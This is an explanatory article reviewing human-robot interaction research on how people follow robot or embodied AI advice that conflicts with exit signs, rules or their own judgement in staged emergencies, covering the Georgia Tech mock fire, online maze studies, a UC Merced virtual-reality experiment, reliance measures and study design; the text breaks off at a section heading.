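# How people respond when a robot or embodied AI assistant gives advice that conflicts with rules or their own judgement under time pressure

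## What counts as following conflicting advice from an embodied assistant?

An embodied assistant is an AI adviser with a physical robot body or a visible virtual one, such as an animated figure on a screen. Its advice sometimes contradicts a rule, a safety sign, another adviser or the person's own judgement, and a deadline or danger may leave the person little time to check it. Researchers in human-robot interaction stage such situations to find out how often people follow the advice and what changes their minds.

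Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an influential experiment at the university in which volunteers followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey behind a closed door. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in by was elsewhere and had exit signs. A hidden researcher was steering the robot, a method known as a Wizard of Oz study.

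*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main part of the experiment followed the robot. Paul Robinette, one of the researchers, gave R&D World a count for all 42 volunteers, including those in smaller exploratory studies: 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left by the marked exit. The share who followed is therefore 88%, or 93% if the two who waited count as following. That difference is small, but it is much harder to say what the 37 were thinking and whether they would have been wrong to follow the robot in a real fire.

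### Compliance, reliance and trust

Compliance means doing what the assistant asks or recommends in a given case, whatever the reason. *More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) gives simple examples, such as following a robot when it says to or handing it an object when it asks for one. Reliance is the extent to which an assistant's advice determines what a person does over many decisions.

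An observer can see whether a person follows advice, but trust is a belief that the observer has to infer or ask about. Much of the field starts from Lee and See's definition in *Trust in automation*, which describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the machine completely. For AI advice, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise distinguishes accepting vulnerability to an adviser from acting on the adviser's recommendation.

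Trusting an assistant and following its advice often go together, but either can occur without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues) cites an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot's erratic behaviour made people think it less reliable and trustworthy, but had no effect on their willingness to carry out its odd requests.

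Volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway could have walked to the back exit for several reasons. They might have been in too much of a hurry to weigh the alternatives, felt it rude to ignore a guide that was waiting for them, or assumed that the experimenters had put the robot there and wanted people to go along with it. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue more generally that following a robot indicates trust only if the person feels at risk and also feels that they have a choice, and someone in a burning building they don't know may not feel that they have one. They add that Robinette and colleagues asked participants directly whether using the robot meant that they trusted it, which may have nudged people towards saying yes. When Weerawardhana and colleagues asked people why they would comply in imagined encounters, the answers included panic and not knowing where else to go.

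Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, are less strict. They treat a decision to use a system as a proxy for trust, though they acknowledge that habit or mindlessness can look the same from outside. This proxy seems reasonable in their study, where participants imagined leaving a cat with a feeding robot for four weeks and chose, for each day, between going on safari and driving to a village to check on the feeding. People who stop checking when they have time to think and a real alternative are probably showing some confidence in the robot. A single hurried choice in a corridor is much weaker evidence of trust, and it is safer to call it compliance unless the researchers also measured what people believed.

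Overtrust means trusting or following an assistant more than its reliability warrants. Ullrich and colleagues contrast it with calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, and with distrust, which falls short of it. Overtrust is easy to confuse with automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, including when other information contradicts it. Complacency is paying less attention to whether the machine is working properly. A person who sees the exit sign but discounts it because a robot points the other way is showing automation bias. A person who never looks for a sign because the robot seems reliable is being complacent. Either might overtrust the robot by assuming it knows more about the building than it does.

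The EU's AI Act also addresses automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers of high-risk AI systems must enable human overseers to stay aware of a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for people's decisions. The article does not specify how much reliance is excessive.

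### Four kinds of conflict

What a person sets aside by following an assistant differs from one experiment to another, and the difference affects what compliance can mean.

Sometimes the advice conflicts with a stated rule. Aroyo and colleagues describe one experiment in which a robot entered a place it wasn't authorised to enter by going in with people who were, and another in which people obeyed a very human-like robot's requests to break existing rules. Even if the robot is right about the facts, it matters whether it has the authority to waive the rule. A person might reasonably think it does if the organisation that made the rule also owns the robot.

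A conflict with visible safety information is closer to a dispute about facts. An exit sign is evidence about the building, but it predates the emergency. A robot could have more recent information, for instance that fire has blocked the stairs behind the sign. The volunteers in Georgia could find out whether the sign or the robot was correct only by walking one way or the other.

The assistant may also contradict the person's own judgement. The person reaches an answer, learns that the assistant disagrees, and either keeps the answer or drops it. Researchers have to record the first answer before the advice arrives, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the person changed their mind or agreed with the assistant all along.

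Lastly, the assistant may contradict another adviser. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), a robot in a simulated emergency directed people one way while a crowd of animated human figures moved another. A participant who ignored the robot may have been following the crowd, so refusing the robot's advice doesn't show independent judgement.

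A robot's advice can conflict with a rule and with a person's own judgement at the same time. In the mock fire, the robot's directions conflicted with the exit signs and also with what the volunteers already knew, since they had walked in through the marked doorway. In another real-world evacuation experiment, *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), a robot led people to a distant and less familiar exit, which conflicts with habit whether or not a sign is in view. About 95% of the 112 participants followed it. Pooling that figure with the share of people who break a rule at a robot's request would be a mistake, because the two don't measure one general willingness to obey machines.

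### When following is the right choice

Georgia Tech's researchers initially hoped that robots could save lives by getting people out of buildings. Earlier research had found that people often don't leave when a fire alarm sounds, and sometimes pass a nearby emergency exit to reach the entrance they know. A robot that overrides those habits could do a lot of good. Aroyo and colleagues also note that complying can be desirable when a robot has better or more up-to-date information than the person.

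Schemmer and colleagues discuss an extreme case from earlier work on automation, in which a machine is right 99% of the time and a person alone is right half the time. Always following the machine improves the results, despite its few errors. They extend this reasoning to machines whose errors show no pattern that a person could detect. The person should always follow such a machine if it does better than they do on average, and never follow it if it does worse. Judging each piece of advice separately helps only when people can spot something wrong with the bad advice. Time pressure probably matters here, because a person with three seconds may be unable to spot anything and have to guess whether they or the machine is usually right.

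The reliability that matters is how often the assistant is right when it and the person disagree, which can be far lower than its overall accuracy. Suppose a person and a robot each answer two-option questions correctly 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They disagree on 18% of the questions, and the robot is right in only half of those. A person who heard that the robot was "90% accurate" and deferred to it in every dispute would still be right only 90% of the time. If an experiment reports only that people deferred 90% of the time, readers cannot tell whether those people did well or badly.

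### The measures

The compliance rate is the share of people who did what the assistant asked, or the share of requests that people followed. It suits one-off situations such as an evacuation. When people make many judgements, researchers can also count how often the final answer matches the assistant's, but this overstates the assistant's influence because it includes cases where the person already had the same answer. In a text-only experiment in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), people with a single AI adviser gave the same final answer as the adviser on 86% of their predictions about strangers' incomes, but switched to its answer in 54% of disagreements.

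The switch rate avoids the problem by counting only disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formula as the number of times people switched to the system's answer divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with it. Neither the switch rate nor the agreement figure accounts for who was right, a criticism Raees and Papangelis (2026) make in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies of AI-assisted decisions.

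Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person accepted the advice, counting only those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, counting only cases where that answer was correct and the advice was wrong. Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on each. A low score on the first measure means under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and a low score on the second means over-reliance (accepting wrong advice).

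In an invented example, a person and a robot disagree on 100 two-option questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The robot is right 40 times and the person 60 times.

| | Robot right, person's first answer wrong | Person's first answer right, robot wrong | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Person switches to the robot's answer | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| Person keeps the first answer | 8 | 24 | 32 |
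| Correct final answers | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Measure | Relative AI reliance: 32/40 = 0.80 | Relative self-reliance: 24/60 = 0.40 | Switch rate: 68%; final accuracy: 56% |

The person corrects 32 wrong answers by following the robot but gives up 36 correct ones. They finish with 56 right, four fewer than if they had ignored it. Judged only on their responses to good advice, they would look like a sensible user, because they accept most of it.

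If the robot is instead right in 60 cases and the person in 40, a person who accepts correct and incorrect advice at the same rates as before will take 48 of the 60 correct recommendations and keep 16 of their own 40 correct answers. That gives 64 correct answers, compared with 40 if they never switched. The switch rate rises only from 68% to 72%, but switching now gains 24 correct answers, whereas before it lost four. At these acceptance rates, the person breaks even when the robot is right in about 43% of disagreements.

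The rate at which people switch their answers to match advice doesn't show whether they were right to switch. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with text-only advice from an AI. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. People who received the advice without an explanation accepted it in 30% of the cases where it would have corrected them, and resisted it in 72% of the cases where it would have misled them. Their accuracy went from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. A second group also saw highlighting of the words that had influenced the AI's judgement. This group accepted correct advice more often (39%) and resisted wrong advice about as often (69%). A switch rate would have shown that the second group switched more, but not that most of the extra switching was to correct answers.

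These measures require a first answer, a second answer and a known correct answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected answers in two or more steps. Evacuation studies mostly yield compliance rates, because each volunteer chooses once and does not first record which exit they would have taken without advice. Experiments in which a robot comments on a long series of judgements can yield switch rates, and also both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures if the task has correct answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that moral advice may have no single correct answer. In that case, researchers can count how often people changed their minds but have no correct answer for judging whether they should have.

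## How do researchers stage a dangerous or urgent task safely?

An experiment on conflicting advice has to make people feel at risk without putting them in much danger. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes the usual sequence for evacuation experiments. A participant meets the robot, goes to a meeting room and starts an ordinary task. An emergency interrupts the task, the robot offers to lead the way out, and the participant fills in a survey afterwards. The main difficulties are getting people to believe in the emergency and making sure they could refuse the robot's offer.

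### Building the experiment

*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a virtual-reality (VR) experiment about a shooting on a university campus. At the start, a physical robot in the laboratory tells participants a cover story, that the researchers want feedback on possible new campus buildings, and says it will accompany them into the simulation. The cover story is used because people who know that an experiment is about obeying robots may obey, or refuse, for the researchers' benefit. Participants then put on a headset and see a virtual copy of the laboratory, with the robot standing in the same place. They sit in a swivel chair and move through the simulation by sliding their feet.

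Nothing bad happens in the first building. The robot gives a tour, tells participants that they can go anywhere, and follows them for two minutes while they explore. It asks them to lead the way out by any exit they like, and they learn that every visible exit will work in later buildings too. Without this phase, participants might assume that the simulation works only if they stay with the robot, as in many video games, and follow it for that reason rather than because they trust it.

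In the second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors, which show that it is fallible. The robot in Georgia Tech's mock fire made similar errors with some volunteers, entering the wrong room and circling twice before it found the right one. For several others it stopped moving, and Georgia Tech reports that an experimenter told them it had broken down.

A robot's staged errors are useful only if people notice them. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) tested several ways for a robot guide to fail in an online maze. When the robot searched everywhere except the area with the exit, some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. When it kept driving into a wall, people didn't understand that it was stuck. The researchers settled on two failures, taking a long detour and stopping in a corner far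 from the exit.

The staged shooting starts a few seconds after participants finish rating the second building. They hear shots and screams and see someone die, and they can hide behind a nearby whiteboard. The robot first asks them to follow it, then recommends hiding when they could leave by a nearby exit. Finally, it heads for a distant exit near the shooter while other people escape through closer ones. The researchers record how much of the robot's guidance each participant follows.

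In the maze, people decided whether to use the robot before each round began. This gave researchers a clear yes or no, but participants weren't choosing in the middle of an emergency. A yes-or-no record can also miss a change of mind. Wagner describes a virtual evacuation in which some people appeared to start towards the robot's exit and then turn to follow a crowd. He adds that movement records often conflict with what people say they did.

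Researchers end by debriefing participants, explaining what the experiment was about. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the VR procedure in which the physical robot first tells participants that it is glad they are okay. Participants complete one more survey before the debriefing, so that learning the experiment's purpose doesn't affect their answers.

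### The main formats

Mock evacuations in real buildings come closest to an actual emergency. Participants hear a real alarm and walk down a real corridor, but researchers can surprise each person only once, and they need a robot that works. As of 2021, Wagner knew of no robot outside simulations that could lead evacuees all the way to an exit by itself, which is one reason researchers use the Wizard of Oz method.

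Having a hidden operator control the robot lets researchers study how people would respond to abilities that robots don't yet have. But an operator who sees a participant hesitate may wait a little longer or gesture once more, which introduces error. A strict script reduces this problem. Researchers should also ask participants afterwards whether they suspected that a person was controlling the robot, because those who did may have been trusting the operator rather than the robot.

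Virtual evacuations can run without a human operator controlling the robot. In Robinette and colleagues' virtual maze, the robot followed a fixed series of points and waited at each one for the participant to catch up. They recruited 106 online workers for one version of the maze and 129 for another, which would be very hard to do in a real building with smoke.

Image identification tasks involve many quick judgements instead of one. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether they were looking at enemy combatants or civilians, and a robot disagreed with them at random. Because the disagreement was random, people who changed their minds were not responding to better information. This format lets researchers measure how often people switch their answers, but participants have to imagine the danger.

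In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people solved a series of reasoning problems with a robot they were told was still in training and might make mistakes. They waited for its recommendation before giving their own answer, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Withholding this feedback stops people from learning how accurate the robot is during the task. But because they gave no answer before hearing the recommendation, the procedure cannot measure how often they changed their minds in response to it.

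Simulated missions last longer and involve more choices. Participants in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) imagined they were firefighters, wore a hard hat and worked alongside two wheeled robots controlled by hidden operators. They scanned codes that stood for inspection tasks, some of which required them to call one of the robots on a tablet. Researchers can treat which robot people call, and whether they call the same one again after a problem, as evidence of reliance. These missions are less suited to studying a direct conflict, because people can often avoid relying on a robot they doubt.

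### Making the danger and the hurry credible

Participants in a mock emergency know they have signed up for an experiment, so an alarm alone may not frighten them. Researchers at Georgia Tech added artificial smoke to the alarm. In the virtual fire that Wagner and colleagues built, smoke spreads quickly and bystanders collapse as the robot leads the participant past them. *Crowd Behaviour during High-Stress Evacuations in an Immersive Virtual Environment* (2016) describes an escape task with dim light, blinking red lights and fires blocking three of the four exits. Participants lost points for failing to escape and for bumping into each other.

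Pictures of fire lack heat and smell, so *The Heat is On* (2019) uses a virtual evacuation that engages more of the senses. Some people may imagine the missing sensations. LTH's *Virtual Reality in the Fire Lab* (2018) describes a virtual hotel room that replicated some conditions of the 1980 MGM Grand fire in Las Vegas, and a couple of participants said it was so realistic they could smell smoke. Yet Arias, in a doctoral thesis on virtual fire experiments, concludes that visual realism isn't enough to make people treat a virtual fire as a threat. Arias adds that social norms from the physical world may not carry over into a virtual one.

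To make a task urgent, researchers need to penalize people for being slow. Robinette and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in different versions of the maze. In one, people started with a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. In the other, they had 60 seconds to get out of a building and "survive", with a countdown and an emergency message in the middle of their view. Only about half of the people in the bonus version ranked money as their main motive, while the rest were divided between saving time and having fun. The researchers came to doubt that a small bonus was a good substitute for danger.

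The stakes in a staged task can also be uneven. Ullrich and colleagues had participants leave an imaginary cat with a feeding robot. Participants saw jungle pictures and interesting facts if they trusted the robot, and an annoying video of a car trip if they went to check. The reward for trusting was small but real, while the risk to the cat was fictional, which probably pushed the trust rate up. The researchers acknowledge that people might have chosen differently with their own pets.

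The simplest way to find out whether participants took the danger seriously is to ask them. Robinette and colleagues required everyone to explain their decisions, and excluded people whose comments were missing, nonsensical or repetitive. Several of the remaining participants wrote about real pressure to get out, and some who failed to escape in the first round were upset. Others compared the task to getting a high score in a video game. They were engaged, but a person chasing a high score may take risks that a frightened person wouldn't. *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* used ratings of emotional state and of presence, the feeling of being in the virtual place, but had only nine participants.

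Physiological measures don't depend on what participants are willing to report. The VR system that simulates a campus shooting can track pupil size and grip strength as signs of arousal, though pupils also widen in dim light. Eye tracking may be more useful because it can show whether a participant looked at an exit sign before following the robot. This helps distinguish automation bias from complacency.

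### Deception and distress

An ethics committee, called an institutional review board at American universities, has to approve these experiments. Wagner describes the central dilemma as a choice between a convincing sham emergency, which could make someone panic and get hurt, and an unconvincing one, which may produce worthless data. Telling participants everything beforehand would remove the surprise, so researchers have to decide how much to hold back.

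In the simulated campus shooting, participants learned before consenting that the program would choose events that could happen at a university, from teaching to life-threatening emergencies. They weren't told that an emergency was certain, and the uneventful first building encouraged them to relax. This seems a reasonable compromise, because anyone unwilling to face a simulated emergency could decline. But the sample therefore leaves out such people, and the rest had some warning. In the physical experiment in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, by contrast, the smoke alarm surprised participants.

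VR removes most of the physical danger but not the distress. Holbrook and colleagues were adding full-body suits that stimulate muscles and nerves electrically, so that a simulated injury would hurt. The pain would give people a real reason to avoid bad advice, but it would also make the usual safeguards more important, such as telling participants about the pain in advance and letting them stop at any time.

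Some protections come at the end of the experiment. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, the researcher used the debriefing to confirm that participants had had a good experience overall. The maze researchers paid everyone the full bonus for both rounds, however slow they had been, because participants couldn't control the robot's behaviour. Debriefed participants may tell others about the experiment, though. Wagner warns that word of a sham emergency can spread quickly at a university and advises running such experiments over only a few days and nights, which limits how many people can take part.

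### Do virtual experiments predict what people do in real buildings?

*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* most directly tests whether people behave in VR as they do in a physical evacuation. The researchers preregistered their plan and rebuilt an earlier physical experiment in VR. In both settings, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although closer and more familiar ones were available. People's choice of exit, the time they took to leave and their trust in the robot closely matched across the two settings. Models built from VR movement data also predicted people's paths in the physical building, with a mean error of 0.42 centimetres. An earlier paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*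 (2023), describes similar models built from video of 14 people in physical evacuations.

The original physical experiment appears to be the one in *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation*, which had 112 participants and the same design. If so, nearly everyone followed the robot both in person and in VR. This is good evidence that VR can reproduce the overall rate of following in that situation. It is weaker evidence that VR would reproduce a difference between conditions, such as between a reliable robot and a faulty one, because a rate near 100% leaves little room for a difference to show.

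Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* reports an experiment without a robot, in which 150 people heard a fire alarm in a real room or a matching virtual one, alone or with a bystander. Those in VR responded less strongly to the alarm. In *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms*, a paper on how pedestrians react to hostile emergencies, Shipman, Majumdar and colleagues note that nobody had yet fully validated VR experiments of this kind.

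The mock fire and the online maze also produced different results. About half of the people whose maze robot failed in the simulated emergency refused it in the next round, whereas volunteers in the mock fire followed a robot that had made mistakes. The medium may explain some of this difference, but the conditions of the choice also differed, since maze users chose before the clock started and the volunteers chose in front of a smoky corridor. Wagner says physical experiments designed to confirm his laboratory's simulations have had mixed results. He suggests using simulations to find the most promising factors and then testing those in realistic conditions.

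People can get the same scores for different reasons. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to guard computer servers in two campus buildings. Half walked through the real buildings, and half moved through a copy on a computer screen at their own measured walking speed. Robots patrolled the server rooms and sent an alert when they detected a hacker. The servers also heated up, and participants could cool them remotely only below 80°C. Above that, they had to go to the server room, which put them under time pressure.

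The two groups' trust scores did not differ significantly. In interviews, however, people in the real buildings linked their trust to the robots' physical presence and to their own observations. They often wanted to check an alert with their own eyes, and one called the robots "glorified security cameras". People in the virtual version relied more on the robots' record of accurate alerts and tended to describe the robots as assistants or teammates. The virtual group also patrolled more, while people in the real buildings mostly stayed in the monitoring room. The real task was more physically demanding, and the virtual one was more mentally demanding.

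With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in trust. The researchers who sorted the interview comments into themes knew which group each person was in. The robots also gave alerts rather than advice that contradicted a rule. Still, the interviews suggest a risk in relying on virtual experiments. If people trust a virtual robot mostly because of its record, a false alert might damage that trust more than it would in a real building, where people were already checking.

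*Do robots need bodies?* (Hindi, 2026) reports on a *Science Robotics* paper in which University of Michigan researchers argue that the field should ask when, where and for whom a virtual robot will do, rather than whether virtual robots are valid substitutes in general. Lionel Robert, one of the paper's four authors, says some experiments find an effect of physical presence and others don't, which suggests to him that nobody understands why presence matters. A physical robot may be essential for tasks that involve handing over objects, moving through shared space or physical risk. A virtual one may be enough for studying spoken cues and persuasion, though Robert says this is not yet known.

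By this reasoning, an on-screen robot is a plausible substitute when its only role is to disagree with someone's reading of an image. An evacuation is harder to simulate because it combines spoken or gestured directions with movement through a dangerous space. Dallas and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people let a robot come closer in the real world than in VR. Such a difference could affect how people follow a robot guide down a corridor. In *Validating Virtual Reality for Studying Multimodal Human-Robot Interaction in Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (July 2026), Arunachalam, Singamaneni and Alami wrote that researchers still did not understand well enough whether VR captures how people and robots move around each other.

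### The comparison groups a sound design needs

A compliance rate means little unless researchers know what people would have done otherwise, so they need comparison groups with no robot, with a human adviser, with a reliable robot and with no time pressure.

Researchers need a no-robot group to tell how many people the robot influenced. In the mock fire, smoke filled the hallway that volunteers had come in by, so some of them might have headed for the back of the building anyway. In *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had each of their 15 volunteers complete seven scenarios in a simulated emergency, including one without a robot. In the campus shooting scenario, the robot in the baseline group says that there is an emergency and powers down. This shows what people do without its recommendations, although they have still heard its warning and seen it shut down.

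A comparison group with a human adviser would show whether people respond differently to robots. Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that their robot might have become an authority figure. A person in a steward's vest who made the same mistakes and pointed to the same exit might have had just as many followers, or more. Without this group, researchers can show that people followed a robot, but not that they defer to robots more than to anyone else who seems to be in charge.

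If every robot in an experiment is faulty, researchers cannot separate the effect of its mistakes from boredom, curiosity or a general dislike of following robots. The maze experiments show most clearly why a reliable robot is needed for comparison. In the bonus version, 30% of people who had used a faulty robot in the first round declined it in the second, but so did 17% of people with a reliable robot, and the difference was not statistically significant. Several people in the reliable group had no complaint and simply wanted to try the maze alone. In the survival version, 29 of 30 people kept the reliable robot and only 31 of 60 kept a faulty one, so the failure clearly mattered there.

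Both versions of the maze were timed, so they can't show whether time pressure affected people's decisions. Initial use of the robot was lower in the survival version (70%, against 85%), and Robinette and colleagues took this as a sign that people are slower to trust a robot when more is at stake. But the survival robot also had arms and an emergency sign, and the instructions and example outcomes were different. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to keep the danger, the robot and the advice the same and change only the time available. A fire without time pressure is hard to make convincing, so image identification may be a better format for this comparison.

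Combining these groups in one experiment requires many participants. An experiment that compared no adviser, a human, a reliable robot and a faulty robot, each with and without time pressure, would have eight groups. At 30 people per group, as in the maze experiment, it would need 240 participants, more than twice as many as the largest physical evacuation described here. Wagner thinks isolating so many factors is practical only in simulation.

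## Do people follow a robot past the exit in an emergency?

Most people follow a robot past the exit in realistic staged emergencies, although fewer do when its directions look plainly dangerous. All 26 people in the main part of Georgia Tech's mock fire followed the robot away from the marked exit. In a virtual-reality emergency reported in the news in December 2026, 59% followed a robot towards fire or gunfire. Their reasons are less clear, and overestimating the robot is one of several possibilities.

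### The Georgia Tech mock fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* examines whether people who had just seen a robot guide perform badly would still follow it in an emergency. Half of the 26 volunteers had watched the robot lose its way to the conference room minutes before the alarm. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) describes the alarm as a buzzing noise and the words "Evacuate! Smoke! Evacuate!"

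Paul Robinette, who ran the experiment for his doctorate, expected the volunteers to stop following a guide robot that had proved unreliable. He says in *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a news release from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, that his team "absolutely didn't expect" everyone to follow it anyway.

The fact that all 13 people followed the robot rules out a collapse in following after an early mistake, but a moderate drop could easily have gone undetected in such a small group. If the robot's mistakes had put off half of the people who saw them, all 13 would follow in only about one in 8,000 experiments. If the mistakes had put off a fifth, all 13 would still follow in about one in 18.

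The layout may also partly explain why people followed the robot, since the robot was pointing away from the smoke and some people might have gone that way without it.

### A broken robot and a dark room

The other 16 volunteers took part in small follow-ups to test how bad the robot had to look before people stopped following it. Eleven of them (69%) followed it, compared with 100% of the main group. Two waited beside the robot and three left by the marked exit. These counts come from subtracting the main group from the totals that Robinette gave R&D World.

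Computerworld reports that in one follow-up, five people who had seen the robot break down still followed it in the fire. (The article also reports that all 26 people in the main group saw the robot enter the wrong room, but the paper's abstract gives half, which is the more reliable figure.) The breakdown seems a stronger warning than a wrong turn, because an experimenter confirmed it. But the robot was lit up and pointing when the volunteers next saw it, so they may have assumed somebody had fixed it.

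In another follow-up, the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Two people followed its directions and two stayed next to it. Only three of the 42 volunteers used the marked exit in any version of the experiment, so this group had at most seven people, most of whom didn't take the safe way out. The result is striking, but the group is too small for percentages to mean much.

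The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that mistakes made during the emergency were "the only method we found" to persuade participants not to follow the robot. This makes some sense, because pointing into a blocked room is much stronger evidence that a robot doesn't know the fire exits than a wrong turn on the way to a meeting. Some participants appear to have responded to that evidence, though fewer than one would hope.

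### Why did people abandon the robot in the online maze?

In the emergency version of Robinette and colleagues' online maze, people behaved much more as the researchers had expected, and about half stopped using a faulty robot. The type of failure made almost no difference. Of the 30 people whose robot took a long detour, 15 kept using it, as did 16 of the 30 whose robot stopped in a corner.

GTRI attributes the contrast to the lack of a realistic emergency in the simulations. That is plausible, since people at home with a countdown on a screen probably felt less fear than people looking into a smoky corridor. But the maze differed from the mock fire in other ways that could matter as much.

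One difference between the maze and the mock fire was the consequence of the robot's first failure. The maze users had 60 seconds to get out, and the robot that took detours needed about 90. People who kept following it "died", and almost everyone who failed to escape vowed to survive the next round. In the mock fire, the robot's early mistakes added a minute of walking, but the volunteers still reached the right room.

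Before choosing, the maze users also read that about half of people survived on their own and that people with a bad guide typically didn't, so someone with a bad guide had good reason to drop it. Nobody told the volunteers in the mock fire how likely they were to get out alone, and the smoke made the way they knew look like the dangerous one.

Even the people who chose to keep a faulty robot in the maze didn't necessarily trust it. The most common reason in their comments was curiosity (13 mentions), ahead of the belief that the robot was better than searching alone (eight) and the hope that it would improve (six). People can easily act on that curiosity in a game but probably rarely would in a fire, so the maze results may overstate how many people would give a failed guide a second chance.

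Robinette and colleagues say it is hard to tell which setting comes closer to how people would react in a real emergency. The maze does show that people will stop relying on a robot after one failure, so a general faith in machines is not enough to explain why they didn't do so in the mock fire.

### The UC Merced virtual emergency

Colin Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis of the University of California, Merced, led a much larger experiment on the same question, published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. The experiment had 298 participants, all students, according to *За роботом хоть в огонь*, an article in the Russian regional newspaper Подмосковье сегодня.

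The researchers took care to make the emergency convincing. In *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다*, an article for a Korean news site, 홍 (2026) reported that the virtual laboratory copied the real one down to a red stapler on the desk. In the fire scenario, a device around the participant's neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air. In the shooting scenario, participants heard screams and breaking glass that the team had recorded.

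The robot first showed participants around a building, got lost twice and admitted it. When the fire or shooting began, it announced an emergency and told them to follow it. Of the people given these directions, 59% went past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunshots. Headlines tended to leave out the roughly two in five who refused.

#### What happened when the robot was off

When the robot was switched off, everyone fled to safety or hid. These people were almost certainly a separate group, though 홍's article could give the impression that the robot shut down partway through and its followers then stopped following it. In the protocol that Holbrook and colleagues published for the shooting scenario in 2023, the robot powers down only for a baseline group, which never receives any directions in the emergency. Of the other two groups, one meets a human-like robot and the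 other a less human-like one.

The reported percentages fit this design. Подмосковье сегодня describes the 59% as a share of the participants who received dangerous directions, which implies that others received none. The rates for the two kinds of robot were 69% and 49%, which average 59%. If the researchers had counted a third group of similar size, in which nobody went towards the danger, the overall figure would have been about 39%.

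The interpretation depends on whether the groups were separate. If the same people followed the robot and then ran for safety once it shut down, they might simply have noticed the fire by then. If the groups were separate, the people who got no directions show what the others would probably have done without the robot's directions. By that comparison, the directions led most people to walk towards the threat when everyone would otherwise have sought safety. This effect is very large, even though the robot had already got lost twice in the same building.

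The comparison can't show whether people were responding to the words "follow me" or would also have stayed near a robot that was switched on but silent, because the robot stopped giving directions and powered down at the same time.

#### The human-like robot

More people followed the human-like robot (69%) than the less human-like one (49%). Подмосковье сегодня gives the lower figure as 46–49% without explaining the range, which might reflect separate results for the fire and the shooting.

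If the 298 students were divided evenly among three groups, about 99 people met each robot, and the gap of 20 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The difference is probably real, but it could be small or very large. It may also have less to do with looks than the coverage implies. According to Подмосковье сегодня, the human-like robot gestured actively, which would make its directions clearer and more insistent. The experiment is therefore only partial evidence on whether a human-like appearance generally makes people more compliant.

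People who liked the robot were more likely to follow it into danger, whereas their ratings of its intelligence mattered less. In the 2023 protocol, seconds before the shooting starts, participants rate how likable, intelligent and alive the robot seems. If the researchers kept this order, participants weren't using their ratings to justify having followed the robot. But participants weren't assigned to like the robot or not, so those who liked it may have been more agreeable people who might have followed anyone.

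#### Comparing the two emergencies

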